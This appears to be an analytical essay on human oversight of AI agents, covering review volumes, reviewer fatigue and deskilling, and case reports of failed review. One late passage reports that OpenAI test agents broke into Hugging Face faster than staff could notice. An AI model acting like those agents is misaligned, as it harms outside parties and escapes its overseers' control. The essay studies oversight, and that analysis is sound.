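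Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can point a reviewer to difficult choices without making her watch everything. They won't help when the agent is confidently wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

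Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This rate doesn't prove approval fatigue, because a careful reviewer of a very good agent would also accept nearly everything.

Suppose a user gets 1,000 requests and refuses 70. If 70 requests were bad, she may have caught them all. If 200 were bad, she let at least 130 through, so she caught at most 35% of them. If only ten were bad, she refused at least 60 good requests and may have caught all ten bad ones or none of them.

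The share of bad requests therefore limits how careful she can have been, but doesn't determine it. Someone who refused every fourteenth request without reading any would also accept about 93%, and would stop about five of 70 bad requests. To calculate her hit rate, Anthropic would also need to know which requests she refused.

Even then, a user may refuse a harmless command because she would rather do the job another way. The figure also leaves out actions under full auto-approval, which produce no prompts. A change in the figure over time would be more informative. If users accepted 88% of requests in the first hour of a session and 97% in the fourth, and the requests were equally good, fatigue would be a likely explanation.

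### More code than people can read

The best record of what happens when agents produce more work comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

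The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI tools had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase coincided with changes across the whole company.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
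| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. If the percentages in the table start from the same period as the volume figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

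The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this from the queue model if careful attention is scarce and most of the extra work gets a quick look. But a reviewer can read good code carefully and have nothing to say, so an approval without comment, like an accepted permission prompt, doesn't prove carelessness.

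Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review came from a management decision.

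*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds something similar in software projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests that someone other than the author formally reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that much of it came from differences in who submitted the changes.

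Developers who run fleets of agents had much lower review rates than other developers. Their rate fell below 30% across all projects, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so running fleets of agents can't explain all of the difference.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds even less visible review in popular open-source projects, where 61% of pull requests written by agents had no recorded review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. Maintainers may read a change without commenting, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61%.

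Less human review did not lead to an obvious collapse in quality at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes left unmerged rose by about two thirds.

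These results could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that defects are accumulating unnoticed, since developers only undo a change after someone finds a problem. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Ten months is also a short time to judge whether software has become harder to maintain. The evidence against a sudden disaster at this one company is stronger than the evidence that human review can safely be reduced.

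### More papers, and agents that still need steering

Scientific reviewers also have more to read. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) cites figures showing that submissions to NeurIPS's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. It also reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, reached 40,363 amid a surge of low-quality automated papers. In 2026 arXiv introduced monthly submission limits for each author and stricter moderation.

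AI can't account for all of this growth, because machine learning was already attracting more researchers before agents could write papers. But reviewers have the same workload whoever wrote the papers. To keep their assignments at the 2020 level, NeurIPS would need more than three times as many reviewers. Limiting submissions per author slows how quickly papers arrive but doesn't make them easier to check.

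Inside AI companies, people still intervene often when agents do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Task length is the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases.

OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering. That is plausible, but the figure shows only that people intervened, and some interventions may have been unnecessary. The figure also covers only successful tasks. Failed tasks could have had more interventions, since people may well step in more often when a project is going badly. To find out how much the steering helped, OpenAI would have to let some agents work on similar tasks without intervention.

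By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent the whole day checking agents would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI's researchers also plan experiments and interpret results, so they must be leaving much of the agents' activity unread.

Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened less often in Claude Code sessions between August and December 2025. The average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and both companies sell the products they are measuring, so independent checks would be valuable.

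### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most used agents every day. The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, and the care they reported taking depended on what the code was for. One described reading and approving every line of serious software, because colleagues might rely on the developer to know exactly how it works. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

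Several described shortcuts, either treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done or taking passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time but leave a predictable gap in oversight, as the laboratory experiments on agents showed.

The developers rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. This casts some doubt on the claim that experienced users have moved from approval to monitoring. These users may instead wait for an obvious sign of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Anthropic's finding that many interruptions concern slow, stuck or excessive work fits this explanation, though the interviews took place earlier and involved several different agents.

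Leaving an agent unwatched may be sensible when the task is small. Many of the developers broke projects into pieces they could test separately, partly to have less to review at once. They also had little reason to think intervening midway would work. One said that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

An agent asked to fix one fault in finished code might change other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to review everything again. If a full review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of fixes, the developer spends 80 minutes reviewing, including the first review. To save time, she might understandably check only the fault she reported, and could then miss a new one.

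Survey answers don't show what developers actually did, since someone who claims to read every line may sometimes skip a few hundred. Company records show approvals made without comment, but not whether the reviewer read the code. Researchers could learn more by asking developers what they checked in particular pull requests and comparing the answers with logs of which files they opened.

Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, so its averages may be a poor guide to how judges and scientists behave. Anthropic cautions that users may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields such as law and medicine, where checking an agent's output can take as much expertise as producing it. In the Pakistani trial of an AI chatbot for judges, the conversation records showed what judges asked but not whether they verified the answers.

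### Whether agents wear reviewers down

Heavy use of agents might also make people worse at reviewing them. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A developer who once spent those hours writing code herself may now get much less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about deskilling to agents. Reviewing an agent takes expertise and critical judgment, but people who use agents get fewer chances to practice either. They add that even experts can rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses one to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

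In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study at several centres of whether endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, lost skill after exposure to AI during colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as evidence of deskilling and of a reduced ability to notice abnormalities. Because the study was observational, other changes at the centres, such as a different mix of patients, might explain part of any decline. Spotting an abnormality on a screen is also a different skill from judging a legal argument or an experimental design.

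They also mention early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. This is weaker support for deskilling, because it might only mean that the task took less effort. Someone who puts less effort into one essay may still be able to write a good one later.

Developers find unfamiliar code hard to review. One told Dhanorkar and Passi that changing something as small as a font size took quite a while because an agent had written the code. But that developer may have been as skilled as ever and not have known this particular program, in which case they needed time to read it rather than the practice needed by someone who has forgotten how to program.

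Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user may approve an agent's work because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the next version on it, the new version may produce even smoother summaries that users check less carefully. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, which makes the first step plausible. No one has yet shown that companies' training has weakened human review in this way.

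They propose changes to both the agent and the workplace. An agent could ask the user to record her own decision before it shows a recommendation or, before a risky action, ask what evidence would change her mind. It could also group related actions so that she can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also assign reviews to people who don't benefit from approving the agent's work, and drop output targets that penalize careful checking.

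The software company in He and colleagues' study had such a target. The company would lose little directly by dropping it, but regular work without AI would take a lot of time from review. A reviewer who worked without AI one day in five would have a fifth less time for review, and nobody knows whether she would need more or less than that to maintain her skills.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. These signs are as ambiguous as the 93% figure, because a reviewer may speed up when she has learned an agent's habits or when the agent has improved. Planted errors are a better test, and an employer could give a reviewer who misses one a break, a new assignment or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use it to judge staff.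 Reviewers who feared this could start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they reply that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. Their reply fits the laboratory evidence, in which explanations haven't reliably improved people's decisions. Better tools could still help by reducing how much a person has to read.

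Another objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that they won't need vigilant reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that a system trained on human approval inherits the weaknesses of the people who approve. This is a good argument for keeping oversight now, but it is less persuasive about every future system, because developers might find training signals that don't depend on tired users.

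The strongest objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions the user has to authorise, rather than returning a page to read, and that they are changing faster than people can adjust. But they lack direct evidence that reviewing agents for months makes people catch fewer errors. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often than beginners do, which could be a sign of adaptation. In the laboratory study of silent defects, frequent agent users fixed about as many defects as other participants, which doesn't clearly support either side. A company could test this by planting errors every few months in work checked by the same group of reviewers, and randomly assigning half the reviewers to spend one day a week without an agent.

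## Case reports of oversight that failed or worked

Usage records show how often people step in, but rarely why someone missed a particular mistake. Court orders, judges' letters and regulators' findings sometimes show this, because somebody had to explain afterwards who saw what and when.

### Invented citations

Lawyers sometimes cite court decisions that a chatbot invented. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot is a reviewer in the loop, since the brief goes to court only if she signs it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that by signing, she also certifies that the filing isn't legally frivolous.

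*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, describes the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Poor access to the sources may have been part of the problem at the research stage.

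Then the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith, including "acts of conscious avoidance". The lawyers had received a specific warning and had time to act on it, so the condition they failed to meet was the intention to find out whether the decisions were real.

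A lawyer's own account of how she checks citations may be unreliable. Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer who filed two briefs with invented citations, told the court that she manually checks case names and citations against legal databases, so a survey of lawyers' habits would have counted her as a careful reviewer. In a ruling reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called her claim "obviously false" for these briefs, because a manual check would have exposed each fake instantly. He fined her $2,500.

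In a 2026 Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft of a filing that a lawyer had written with Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards then found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

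The clerk had the skill and took the time, but apparently had no authority to hold the brief back until someone had checked the second draft. The lawyer did have that authority, but he believed the tool's corrections even though he knew it had just invented quotes. If he had returned the new draft to the clerk, the clerk might well have caught the remaining seven.

Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

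People without lawyers and practising lawyers probably fail to catch invented cases for different reasons. Someone without a lawyer may not know that chatbots invent cases, or may have no legal database to search. A practising lawyer nearly always has some way to look up a citation. Time pressure is a poor explanation for most of these failures, because confirming that a case exists takes a minute or two and lawyers usually have days or weeks to prepare a brief. The Straits Times does report that time pressure makes the problem worse, and a lawyer with a filing due at midnight may skip the check.

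### Two judges who withdrew their orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded answers, and both judges explained what had happened.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotes, some attributed to the defendants. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He added that the opinion was an early draft that had entered the court record without the usual levels of review.

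Neals and his law clerks had the authority to stop the opinion and the means to check it. The lawsuit dated from 2021, and nothing in his letter suggests a deadline. By his account, neither he nor his clerks knew that the draft needed special care or was about to go out. His chambers formally had a human in the loop, but a draft could become a court order without that person reviewing it.

Three weeks later, on 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi made a similar error when it issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that somebody had posted an early draft instead of a final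 one. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

In both cases, the parties' lawyers found errors that the judges' staff had not checked for. In New Jersey, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. The company wasn't asking Neals to reconsider his decision, according to the ABA Journal. In Mississippi, lawyers on both sides noticed the mistakes, according to the Clarke County Tribune. The state's lawyers consulted their opponents and asked for a correction two days after the order, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

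Lawyers are well placed to catch such errors because they know who the parties are and what their own clients said, and they have a professional reason to read every line. A defendant without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a bail ruling relied on an invented precedent.

In the Mississippi case, too, only some of the errors were caught. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Wingate's replacement order still cited a decision that doesn't exist. By then, his chambers knew that the first version contained invented material and what kinds of error to look for. They replaced it a day after the request, so they may have hurried, but checking whether each cited case exists would have been an obvious first step. In his letter, Wingate blames a draft that skipped review. The error in the replacement suggests that a review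 might have missed some of the errors anyway, though the letter doesn't describe how anyone checked the second version.

PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the later appeal ruling at length, says Wingate incorporated the replacement into a longer-lasting injunction. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the injunction and gave the case to another judge. The court also found serious faults in Wingate's legal reasoning, so the invented material only partly explains its decision.

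Neals turned his unwritten ban on generative AI into a written one and strengthened his review policy. Wingate now has a second law clerk review each draft independently before he sees it, and his staff must print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the draft. The printing rule is more promising than the second review, because staff will discover that a case doesn't exist when they try to print it, while a second clerk might trust a plausible citation just as the first one did.

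However, printing cases wouldn't expose an invented witness, because someone has to compare the order with the case file to catch that. Better review also doesn't help if staff can still post a draft that nobody has reviewed. A filing system that accepted an order only after the judge personally confirmed the final version would address that problem more directly, provided she read it first.

A judge can also introduce the error. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases. Rules that make clerks submit their work to the judge would not have prevented the error.

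### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely written. They covered 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

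OpenAI withdrew three preprints one day after releasing 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one preprint and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

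OpenAI's staff could have held the three manuscripts back, since they had the text and the company chose the release date. But a reader has to know the field to notice that one wrong sign ruins an argument, and few people could do that across algebra, geometry, number theory and logic. Even specialists struggled with some of the writing. Infobae cites Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, whose colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. The missing condition was epistemic access, because there were too few qualified readers and some of the proofs were hard to read.

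OpenAI had handled a much smaller release differently. It wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and that they took responsibility for their correctness. The larger release had 722 manuscripts, so much of the checking fell to outside mathematicians who hadn't agreed to do it.

The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection in the first few days and experts presumably looked first at the most famous problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the proofs without Lean versions.

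Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it can't check whether the code matches the written argument. On 8 September, OpenAI released its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, with a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who trusted the paper because the code ran without errors would have relied on an argument that no computer had checked.

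OpenAI chose to have a later result reviewed before publication. On 26 October, it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page text private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. They want to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This could prevent another embarrassing withdrawal, but it leaves the checking to five people, whereas publishing the earlier result allowed mathematicians everywhere to look for the sign error. Since a wrong proof mostly wastes other researchers' time, early publication with a clear warning seems defensible, at least if the volume doesn't overwhelm the people who might check it.

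### The A-Lab's new materials

In an earlier case, outside experts disputed the results of an automated laboratory. The A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, uses AI to plan recipes for inorganic materials, robots to follow them, and software to identify the products from X-ray measurements. In November 2023, its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

Chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined the products one by one and concluded, in a 2024 article in PRX Energy, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known substances. The A-Lab's predictions gave every element its own position in the crystal. In many real materials, different elements share positions at random, and they argued that the software had misidentified such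 disordered, known compounds as new, ordered ones.

The A-Lab's scientists and Nature's reviewers could have questioned the results before publication, since they had the X-ray data and did not have to decide within minutes. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, though he accepted that a person could analyse the measurements more carefully. His defence is reasonable for the robots' ability to make compounds, but the claim that the compounds were new depended on the analysis.

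It isn't clear whether the people who approved the paper lacked the specialist knowledge to see the problem or had it and didn't examine each product closely enough. If they lacked the knowledge, the laboratory needed a crystallographer on the team; otherwise, it needed someone with time to inspect 41 results, which would have taken far longer than letting the software do it.

### When people have only minutes

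Speed mattered at Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its trading program was ordinary software rather than AI, but staff oversaw it much as people on the loop oversee AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

In the days before the failure, a technician at Knight installed new code on seven of the firm's eight trading servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old, defective function. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight's written procedures didn't require it. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades.

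Staff could have noticed the problem almost an hour and a half before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned an error in the trading program. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading started, the firm lost about $10 million a minute. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person watching the screen. The tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't show each account's limits, and its figures lagged during heavy trading. Staff then tried to fix the problem without understanding the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

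A second technician could have compared the eight servers the day before, without time pressure. During trading, an automatic limit that stopped new orders once losses or positions passed a threshold would have helped far more than a more attentive person at the screen.

Human oversight was also too slow in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

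One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would have needed about 194 hours to review them all, but the intrusion lasted at most 72 hours. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, a week after the intrusion had ended, so its staff lacked timely information more than authority. A few more people reading messages would have made little difference, though software that flagged unusual activity might have helped staff see where to look.

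### Why failures leave more records than catches

The SEC wrote its order about Knight because the firm had lost so much money. If a second technician had noticed on 31 July that the eighth server lacked the new code, she would have copied it across, and nobody outside the firm would have heard about the mistake. Likewise, the public knows about the error the Louisiana clerk caught only because the lawyer then filed a brief with seven more bad quotes and had to explain himself to the judge.

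When a reviewer catches an AI error, she usually just deletes the sentence. She has no reason to report it, and her employer may not want clients to know how close they came to a mistake. Errors that nobody notices leave no record either. Charlotin's database mostly contains errors that the person filing the document missed, an opponent or judge noticed, and the judge mentioned in a written decision.

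The number of entries therefore doesn't show how often lawyers catch invented citations. Suppose chatbots put invented citations in 10,000 draft briefs. Lawyers catch 9,000, the other 1,000 reach court, and judges mention 600 of those in their decisions, which puts them in the database. If there were only 2,000 such drafts and lawyers caught 1,000, then 1,000 would still reach court and 600 would still enter the database. But the lawyers would have caught 50% of the errors instead of 90%.

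The growth of the database is equally hard to interpret. Lawyers may be using AI more or checking it less, or judges may have learned to look for fake cases. Official figures don't show which of these explains the growth. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate in 2025 that it didn't systematically track nationally how judges respond to AI problems in filings.

Hindsight can also make a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Knight's 97 emails seem like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30. To judge whether ignoring them was careless, we would need to know how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. If there were hundreds, an employee who halted trading over each one would have had a very high false override rate.

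Courts and companies could fill part of the gap by recording the errors that reviewers catch as they happen. Pilots and air traffic controllers similarly report near misses through confidential systems. A law firm could log every invented citation that its staff removed before filing, and a court could do the same for draft orders. People who report errors would need protection from punishment, since a clerk who feared blame for using a chatbot might delete the fake case without reporting it.
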